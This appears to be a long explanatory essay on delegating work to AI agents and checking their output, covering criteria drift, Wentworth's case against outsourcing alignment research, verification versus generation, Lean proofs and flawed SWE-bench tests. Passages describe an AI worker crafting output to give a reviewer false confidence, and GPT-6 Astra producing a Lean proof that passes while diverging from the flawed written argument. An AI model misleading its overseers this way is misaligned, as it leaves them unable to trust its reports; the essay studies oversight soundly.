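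Without the reward for answerable questions, the trained model still asked 2.5 questions per report, but its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. A user can paste an error message, for example, but probably can't say in what order the software runs its internal components. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the full report contains the missing answer. By that measure, only about 37% of the questions from either GPT-5 or CLARITI were answerable.

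Both studies used simulated users who had the complete request in front of them, which real delegators don't have. A director who has never thought about returns may not know the company's policy when the agent asks, although they can find out from the finance department. The experiments show what agents gain when the answer exists and somebody supplies it immediately, but they are weaker evidence about cases where the delegator hasn't decided what they want.

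### Why people can't specify everything first

*AI Assisted Work*, a LessWrong post written for managers, argues for settling more beforehand. It defines a prompt as sufficient when the agent can complete the work "without arbitrary choice". Its example is a request to read five quarterly earnings reports and write a memo proposing a strategy for fixing any shortfalls. The agent can produce a thorough-looking memo, but what counts as a shortfall depends on how much risk the company accepts, and the earnings reports are unlikely to include that. A better request would specify that the company can't tolerate signs of a future cash shortage, and when it may borrow.

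The post suggests that the delegator imagine giving the prompt to a stranger who is an expert in the field. Anything the stranger could not work out from the prompt and general expertise is missing from the request. This helps the delegator notice missing local knowledge, such as the company's policy on returns.

As a general standard, however, sufficiency is too strict. Many arbitrary choices, such as the exact length of a short summary, do no harm. The stranger test also depends on the delegator understanding what the job requires, but people often work this out only when they see a result.

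*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), an early study by Shankar and colleagues of people judging language-model outputs, shows how this happens. It describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. Nine experienced practitioners used it to evaluate GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs on a simple task, in which the model had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad and chose the criteria for the automatic checks.

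The nine participants in the study needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they also needed to mark outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had begun by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After looking at more outputs, they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns.

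Everyone had agreed to another criterion, which banned hashtags. But one participant wanted the agent to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Thinking more carefully about the word "hashtag" probably would not have revealed this disagreement before an example came up. One participant said it is "hard to know until you see it", and another thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

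Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria for good output, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. That is a guess, since each participant had at most 40 minutes. The sample was also small and included only people who build such systems.

It is also unclear whether the participants were discovering what they wanted or lowering their standards. Moving from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" could be either. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), in which experts and ordinary users wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs, raises this question about its results. Participants paid less attention to some topics afterwards, perhaps because the examples made other things seem more important. Looking at results can therefore make a delegator forget a requirement as well as discover one.

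Later studies contain clearer cases of discovery. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes people using a system called Attune to develop criteria for scoring text. One participant was using blood loss as a criterion for medical cases and added age after seeing cases involving children, for whom losing blood is more serious. The original criterion had missed this medical fact, so the participant wasn't just getting used to the model's habits. In *iRULER* (2026), participants applied their own scoring guides to real writing, found flaws in the guides' logic and made the descriptions of each level more precise.

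People can judge the same work differently at different times even when their criteria stay the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and repeated one idea without telling them. Agreement between the two ratings of that idea was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to clearly exceed ordinary inconsistency.

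The title overstates the finding a little. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, so the evidence is stronger for inconsistency than for a shift in one direction. The weight researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities hardly changed. They could presumably have written down what they cared about in advance, but this would not have made their scores consistent.

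Zhang and colleagues also tuned an idea-generating system to the first set of ratings. The apparent improvement disappeared after they corrected for changes in how people rated the repeated idea. This suggests that fitting a system closely to one round of ratings may achieve less than it seems to, although the correction depends on one noisy comparison per person and doesn't prove that the tuning was useless.

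These studies support settling some points early and leaving others until there is something to look at. Asking delegators about taste beforehand is often of little use because they don't know the answer yet. A quick draft may be a better way to find out, especially now that an agent can produce one in minutes. The director could ask for one region's figures before the whole report, and a column labelled "gross" might remind them of returns.

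A draft helps only if it shows the choice the agent made. If the same figures are labelled only "sales", the director may approve them and feel more confident than before. A draft also won't show which private files the agent opened while making it. The original request should set limits on file access and on actions the agent can't undo, because the agent may break those limits before it produces a draft.

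### Delegating a problem one does not understand

Drafts help delegators who recognise a problem when they see it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth on LessWrong) is concerned with those who don't. His post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) criticises the idea of using AI systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe, but most of its argument would apply to any client who hires an expert.

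Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some drawn in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain why nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A client who doesn't understand a problem can't specify the right task. They don't know what they need or whether their request makes sense.
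2. It takes some expertise to recognise an expert. A client without it may hire somebody incompetent, or somebody who is happy to hide the difficulties. With an AI system, the equivalent mistake is to prompt or train it into the wrong behaviour.
3. The client and the expert can misunderstand each other while both believe that they have communicated.
4. A client who doesn't notice these failures can't fix them by trying again.
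5. The client's own understanding is therefore the main limit on what they can delegate, and a more capable expert does little to remove it.

This client can't estimate *q* and has a *d* close to zero, so nearly every misunderstanding results in the full *L*.

Wentworth gives an example of a check that works but tests for the wrong thing. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of its proposed plan. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their manager, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that a prediction of typical text is no evidence about the plan.

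Wentworth accepts that better interfaces would prevent some of these mistakes, although their designers would need to know which mistakes to expect. He also thinks a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better, even without becoming an expert.

Jonathan Paulson, in a comment on the post, objected that the argument proves too much. Tim Cook could not have designed an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing could not design a whole aircraft, yet both companies make products that work. He argued that this is possible because people can often be confident that work is right without being able to do it themselves. The examples count against the strongest version of premise 5, even though it remains an open question whether checking work is really easier than producing it.

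Wentworth replied that a leader need only be able to do each piece of the work, apart from parts that the company can buy as standard products. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this and Tim Cook could not, and that this was a major reason why Apple had produced nothing as important since. He supposed that Boeing's aircraft were far worse than they could be. His claim is hard to test, because when a company does well under a leader who lacks the skills, he can always say that it would have done better under one who had them.

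He was more convincing about why delegation works for ordinary clients. A patient usually can't judge a diagnosis, but other doctors can, at least partly. Many services, such as a simple mortgage, are standard enough that the client doesn't need original thinking. In both cases, somebody understands the work even though the client doesn't.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed three conditions under which a client could delegate work without understanding how it is done. A non-expert must be able to tell whether the project succeeded, the client must be able to offer a credible reward for success, and the goal must be achievable. President Kennedy did not need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Wentworth broadly agreed.

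Recognising failure may still not be enough, as the experience of Wentworth's uncle shows. He runs a septic business and paid a developer for an app to track his customers. He could tell that the app was slow and full of bugs, but he couldn't tell which other developer would do better, and he couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app. His *d* was high, but *R* was the price of another app that might be just as bad. Wentworth also doubted that his uncle knew how much better a good app would have been.

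The chief executive is therefore a fair comparison when expert intermediaries and outside feedback make up for what the delegator doesn't know. Engineers at Apple check one another's designs, and customers complain or buy another phone if theirs drops calls. The sales director has similar help if an accountant checks the total before the report goes out. The *d* in the formula is then the organisation's, which can be high even when the director's own is low.

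The comparison fails where feedback is missing or arrives too late. Mistakes in a will may surface only after the person who ordered it has died. Wentworth made a similar point about AI safety in 2023, arguing that there were no significantly smarter-than-human systems to test ideas on and that, by the time there were, it would probably be too late to learn from the results.

Adding intermediaries doesn't fully solve this, because the client still has to choose them. When DirectedEvolution suggested that an AI might help check methods of checking, Wentworth pictured the client from the sketch hiring somebody to verify a plan for verifying the lines. He thought she would do better to draw some lines herself. A chief executive can choose good engineers partly because their earlier products visibly worked. Without such a record, each expert's reputation depends on the opinion of other experts,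 and the client has no independent way to tell whether any of them is right.

Steven Byrnes pointed out that this difficulty isn't specific to delegation. If people can't recognise a good solution to the alignment problem, they will also fail when they do the research themselves. Wentworth answered that people who want to hand the problem to an AI are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, so they have learned less about it than someone who has tried to solve it. Holden Karnofsky said this didn't describe him. He expected AI systems to take over much of the research, and he wanted people to do it themselves now, partly so that they would be better able to hand it over.

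## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Jonathan Paulson replied to Wentworth that people can often be confident in work they could not have done themselves. If checking is generally easier than producing, a weaker judge can supervise a stronger worker, and people can delegate tasks they understand fairly poorly. Checking is clearly easier for some tasks, so the disagreement is mostly about how widely this holds.

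### Answers that are easy to recognise

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve. Checking a finished grid takes a minute or two, because you only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are still there. Similarly, few people could say which two prime numbers multiply to make 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm the answer, regardless of who or what produced it.

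In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike applies to software the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to evaluate it because the bugs may be subtle. But if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

Computer scientists make this idea precise with a class of problems called NP. These are yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this sudoku have a solution?" or "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 100?" A type of question belongs to NP if, whenever the answer is yes, a computer could confirm it quickly given the right evidence. For the sudoku the evidence is a completed grid, and for the number it is the factor. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's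 size, such as its square or cube. The number of ways to fill in a grid grows much faster than that as grids get larger, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

The class P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly without being given any evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. Nobody has proved this, and the size of the gap is also uncertain. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long it must take to find some of these answers. If the proof is correct, some answers can be found faster than researchers had assumed, though P and NP could still differ.

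Wentworth objects that problems belong to NP because their answers are easy to check, so examples from NP show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. The examples also depend on someone having fully defined what counts as a solution, which the rules of sudoku do but a request for last quarter's sales report does not.

### Programs that halt

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is easy. For example, it can print "hello" and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

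Suppose a program *H* could always correctly predict whether a program will halt. Someone could then write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own code and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, running forever if *H* predicts that it will halt and halting if *H* predicts that it will run forever. *H* is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Writing a program that halts is easy, but no general method can check whether any given program halts. This comparison is a little unfair because the producer can choose one simple program, while the checker must handle every possible program. A person given a program that only prints "hello" can easily see that it halts.

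Wentworth thinks checking is hard in practice because of this difference. People who write their own code can stick to methods they understand, but a reviewer has to check whatever arrives, perhaps from a worker trying to fool them. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the product would, as far as anyone knows, have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

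Defenders of the optimistic argument reply that the judge can refuse work that is hard to check. If a number arrives without its factors, the judge can ask for them. If nobody can tell whether a program halts, the judge can ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, someone who wanted a pile of sand over six inches tall, and can't tell whether the one they received is tall enough, can ask for more sand instead of measuring more precisely.

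Good review often works this way, but it has a drawback. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 80 of them right, and the reviewer can follow half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Of the 50 programs they can follow, they accept all 40 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. The table shows the results of accepting or rejecting the 50 they can't follow.

| Programs the reviewer can't follow | Accepted | Right among those accepted | Right programs rejected |
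|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 93 | 80 (86%) | 0 |
| Reject them all | 43 | 40 (93%) | 40 |

Rejecting everything unclear makes the accepted work more reliable, but the reviewer loses half the working programs. The reviewer can recover some of these if the agent can write clearer versions. This takes extra time, and some correct answers may not have a version the reviewer could follow.

The policy also does not catch the three wrong programs that the reviewer believed they had understood. Rejecting work they are unsure about does not help a judge who is confident but mistaken, and a worker trying to fool the judge would aim to create that false confidence.

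Leike's proposal might help here, since a second model could point out the trick. Defenders of the argument cite the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. They find that lay people can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody points them out. If people still disagree about whether code has a security hole, someone can settle the matter by attacking the code.

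Wentworth answers that when people are still fooled after an explanation, they would mostly fail to notice, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He points to juries, which he considers very unreliable even though they hear lawyers criticise each other's arguments. But jurors can go wrong for other reasons, such as inattention or incomplete evidence. The defenders also point out that one could look for flaws that are possible to recognise but take ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone reports them. They knew of no clear examples.

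Even if people can confirm every flaw that a second model reports, they may be unable to confirm that it has found them all. Delegators usually want to know that nothing important is wrong, and this is often harder to show than a single flaw. One input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every input it might receive, and there is often no short piece of evidence for that. If the second model stops reporting bugs, the program may still have some that the model can't find.

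Some claims that nothing is wrong are easier to check. The log of files the sales agent opened is finite, so searching it can settle whether it includes the commission payments.

### Water bottles and outsourced code

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the argument to everyday purchases. It tries to explain why Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on so much. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, which would make it sensible to delegate a lot of work, including AI safety research.

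Wentworth thinks that if he thoroughly researched any of the things he has bought for his house, such as his keyboard, fridge or carpet, he would usually find flaws that he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because buyers don't take them into account. For example, the arrangement of a desk and screen may hold someone's neck at an awkward angle, but the discomfort comes hours later and they may not realise what caused it.

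Christiano's defenders replied that he doesn't think checking is generally easy. For instance, he considers it hard to tell whether somebody is good at their job. They also argued that Wentworth was answering a different claim, since a product can be hard to check and even harder to improve on. Someone who has no idea how to make a water bottle can fill one and see whether it leaks.

The two claims matter for different decisions. Most people should buy a chair rather than build one, even if it has flaws they will never notice. But to decide how far to trust the chair, they need to know how many faults their check would miss. A check that takes a hundredth of the effort of building the chair could still miss half of them.

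Wentworth's claim about household goods also remains untested. He agrees that people could test it, but they would have to study many products in depth. One commenter had the opposite impression, that learning more about popular products mostly showed him clever design he had not appreciated.

Outsourced software is a more convincing example because some of its flaws are hard to see. Wentworth imagines hiring a contractor to write part of an app in the programming language C. He would want to confirm that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. Software tools can prove that code meets a formal specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code, and it requires him to know exactly what he wants.

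In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses a similar example to make the opposite point. Writing the code for a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but he argues that any layperson can quickly check whether it works. A layperson can see whether photos upload and comments appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or would still work with a million more users.

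Anyone who hires a developer will probably get the properties they can check easily, because they can refuse to pay without them. But other properties sometimes matter too. How serious this is depends on *L*, the loss from an unnoticed mistake. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers don't have to catch everything. Wentworth suggests that if missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. The reply was that under the same penalty nobody would feel competent to write one either. Both remarks support delegating work when people can tolerate or correct occasional errors, but offer little support for it when one hidden flaw would be a disaster.

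### Where AI should improve fastest

Wei is mainly interested in what easy checking means for training. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to verify a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that has a solution and is easy to verify. The law depends on five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
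3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. It is possible to rank solutions by quality, and not just mark them right or wrong.

The speed and accuracy of a check matter because a model learns from feedback on a large number of attempts. With a fast and accurate check, developers can give it useful feedback on millions of attempts. If an expert needs an afternoon to check each one, the model gets far less feedback, and if the check is unreliable, the model may learn the wrong thing.

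Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that could hold eleven smaller hexagons of equal size. A computer can measure each proposed arrangement immediately, so AlphaEvolve could improve its answer without relying on human opinion.

Some tasks, at the other extreme, take longer to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it. Wei therefore expects AI to have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability on tasks that are easy to verify.

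For the sales report, this suggests that an agent would get better at calculating totals sooner than at writing a summary that gives each regional lead a fair picture. If so, *p* rises fastest on tasks where review is already good, and more slowly on those where the delegator most needs it to rise. A delegator impressed by an agent's calculations could easily trust its summaries too much.

Part of Wei's evidence is weaker than it looks. He notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that most of these were easy to verify, but also that a benchmark without a fast, objective check would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few comparable measurements of progress on tasks without such a check, and cannot easily tell how much slower that progress has been. The feedback explanation is still plausible, and the strong recent results in mathematics fit the prediction.

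Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. With an answer key, marking a mathematics competition is trivial, and with a good set of tests, a reviewer doesn't have to read every line of a program. But somebody has to write the key or the tests, and any errors or omissions become part of the standard used to judge the work.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

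Mathematics should be among the best cases for mechanical checking. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. Neither fatigue nor an impressive style affects the result.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions of their proofs.

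OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about proofs without a Lean version. Formalising an argument step by step should expose a sign error, so Lean addresses a weakness of human review.

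A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone asks whether there are natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. If they count the natural numbers from 1, as many people do, the answer is no. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean would accept a correct proof that solutions exist. The phrase "natural numbers" is ambiguous, like "sales", and checking the proof would not reveal which meaning the person had in mind.

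Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When the researchers asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors and produced a valid proof. A reader who saw that Lean had accepted this version might wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

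Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. An AI system writes a Lean proof using the written argument as a guide, then revises it until it passes Lean's check. Nothing in this process tests whether the proof still follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by replacing part of it.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had proved that solutions can "blow up", meaning that they stop being well behaved after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean version. One step in the paper concerns an equation with input *F* and solution *G*. Let ‖*F*‖ₙ be the largest size reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *n*. The paper claims that

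‖*G*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

where *C* is a constant that may depend on *m*. The closest result in Lean has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4. That is a weaker result, because it needs control over one more order of derivatives. Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on the fluid's pressure for which the Lean version used a different argument and reached a different formula.

They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models produced two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true may therefore be satisfied with the Lean version, once they have checked its statement. But a mathematician who uses the paper's inequality above in other work would be relying on a step that the cited Lean result doesn't establish.

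Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. This argument has the same limitation as Wentworth's example, because it only rules out a method that works for every possible text. Many texts are easy to interpret, and a reader can ask the author to clarify a particular sentence. The argument is still a reason not to expect any program to take over interpretation completely.

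Mathematicians also want to understand the results, and Lean offers limited help with that. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. That might be a sensible response to receiving many unreadable papers, but it could also mean discarding a correct solution to a problem he cares about.

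OpenAI has been more cautious with another result, a claimed proof about Yang–Mills theory. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This limits the harm if the proof is wrong, but in the meantime nobody else can use it or look for mistakes.

Lean also can't be used to determine which theorems are worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant. Another mathematician could disagree with his choice, but running the proofs through Lean again wouldn't settle the disagreement.

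### Tests that reject correct programs

Software tests are a much less demanding check than formal proofs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that measures how well AI systems fix real software problems, using tests to check their fixes. OpenAI introduced it as a "human-validated subset" of the older SWE-bench benchmark that would measure this ability more reliably.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the set's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the full set. The flaw rate among the other 362 problems could be much lower, because faulty tests are more likely to turn up in problems that models often fail.

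A test can reject a correct solution if it checks for something the problem description left out. For instance, the description might call for a clear error message when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one exact sentence. A programmer who words the message differently has followed the description but fails the test, because the required wording was missing from the description.

In the earlier arithmetic, such tests lower *a*, the share of right outputs that the review accepts. This makes the model look less capable than it is and misleads developers about what to improve. The audit also found that some of the problems had been in frontier models' training data. A model that has memorized the original fix might pass by reproducing the details that a flawed test requires, while a model that works out an equally good solution fails, so the score would partly measure memorization.

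OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. To find the flawed tests, someone had to compare them with what the problems required, even though people had already validated the set. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed the flaws, because a flawed test gives the same wrong result each time.

A mechanical check therefore still depends on human judgement, but the person judges the standard instead of each answer. This can save an enormous amount of work, since a person who has judged one theorem statement or one set of tests can use it to check thousands of answers. However, a single mistake in the standard can affect all of them. If the director has a program check every report against a ledger of gross sales, the program will approve the wrong total each quarter and reject the report of any agent that correctly deducts returns.

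## When intuition is a reliable judge of an answer

Much of the work people delegate has no ledger, test or proof to check it against. A sales director reading a summary for the regional leads, for example, may only be able to judge whether it seems right. Such impressions can be very accurate or almost worthless, and people usually can't tell which from the feeling alone.

### Recognition learned from experience

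*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is about when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was a psychologist known for experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein was known for field studies of people who use it well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

Herbert Simon defined intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the person has learned, and that supplies the answer. The person may not know what the cue was. Anyone who can hear that a friend on the phone is tired has this ability. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, so they can find a good move without calculating every possibility.

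If intuition is recognition, it is reliable only under two conditions:

1. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that really are connected with what the person is judging.
2. The person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues the nurses were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and they could soon find out whether they had been right.

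People who make long-term political forecasts don't meet the conditions for reliable intuition. A study by Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because history is too complex for anyone to learn which signs matter. Feedback also takes years to arrive. Forecasters can therefore become more confident over decades without becoming more accurate.

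When cues are weak, a simple formula often does better than a person because it uses them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared the two. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the person in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

A person's intuition can also be reliable for some parts of a job and poor for others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A sales director might notice an implausible total at once but have no intuition about whether a distributor's figures are honest.

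A person's confidence in a judgement doesn't show whether it is within their skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even if the information itself is poor. It is therefore safer to ask what the person has had a chance to learn. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers now broadly agree that expertise of this kind develops only under particular conditions.

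### Which AI outputs people can judge by feel

An editor who judges the tone of a text meets both conditions fairly well. Editors read thousands of drafts, and authors and colleagues soon tell them when a passage sounds pompous or rude. Everything that determines the tone is also in the text. An apology to a customer can sound insincere whether a person or an AI wrote it, so experience with human writers should carry over to AI drafts. But the editor may not know whether the apology gives the correct refund period, because that depends on a policy outside the text.

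Someone reading a proof in an unfamiliar field doesn't meet the second condition, because they haven't read hundreds of similar proofs and then learned which ones were wrong. A patient who asks an AI about a rash is in much the same position. Doctors can learn to recognise rashes, but the patient may have had only a few. Most of those probably cleared up regardless of treatment, so getting better teaches the patient little about whether the advice was good.

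Readers without relevant experience tend to rely on general cues such as fluency, detail and confidence. These cues had some value with human authors, because people usually find it hard to write smoothly and in detail about something they don't understand. But language models can produce fluent detail whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that 90% of human authors' right answers read well, but only 30% of their wrong ones do. The fact that an answer reads well then triples the odds that it is right. If 95% of an AI's right answers read well and so do 90% of its wrong ones, the same fact hardly changes the odds. A reader who learned to trust good writing by reading human authors may go on trusting it in the AI's answers, where it is weak evidence.

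Steven Shaw of the Wharton School says in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that human experts hedge and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to think. He says AI advice has few such signs of doubt. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several said the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

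People can probably learn new cues for judging AI outputs where they get good feedback. A programmer who runs an agent's code every day may develop a feel for which requests the agent handles badly. But a new model may make different mistakes, including some that no human colleague would make.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm it, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, a director who approves sales reports and never hears a complaint may come to trust their own judgement, but the regional leads might be unable to tell when the figures are wrong.

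Delegation can also reduce the practice that intuition depends on. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. It attributes this to generative AI's ability to take over the reasoning, whereas a calculator takes over one operation. A delegator who stops doing a job may therefore slowly get worse at judging it.

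### Advice that confirms a wrong first guess

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet Kahneman and Klein report that about half of students at top American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% at less selective ones.

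Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles of this kind to study how people treat AI advice. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

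Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over one step, such as a calculation, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

The table shows results from the first and third experiments. In the third, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The two columns on following advice cover only puzzles where the participant consulted the chatbot.

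| | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Followed right advice (*a*) | Followed wrong advice (*b*) | *a*/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.2 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |

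In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed about four in five of its wrong answers. A review multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by *a*/*b*, so the participants' review improved those odds very little. Participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, where participants rated each answer separately, their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

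Rewards and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that participants rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave introduced the two together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Participants also may not have become less dependent on the chatbot. Without rewards and feedback, they scored 11.7 points lower with wrong advice than on their own, and with rewards and feedback they scored 18.7 points lower. This comparison is rough because each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot. They may have rejected more wrong advice mainly because they tried harder and solved more puzzles themselves.

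In the second experiment, about half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without AI was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for those without a time limit. The participants with a time limit followed wrong advice about as often as the others (72.3% against 74.6%). Those under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Pooling the three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimate that time pressure made people less likely to reject wrong advice and find the right answer, but the estimate is very imprecise.

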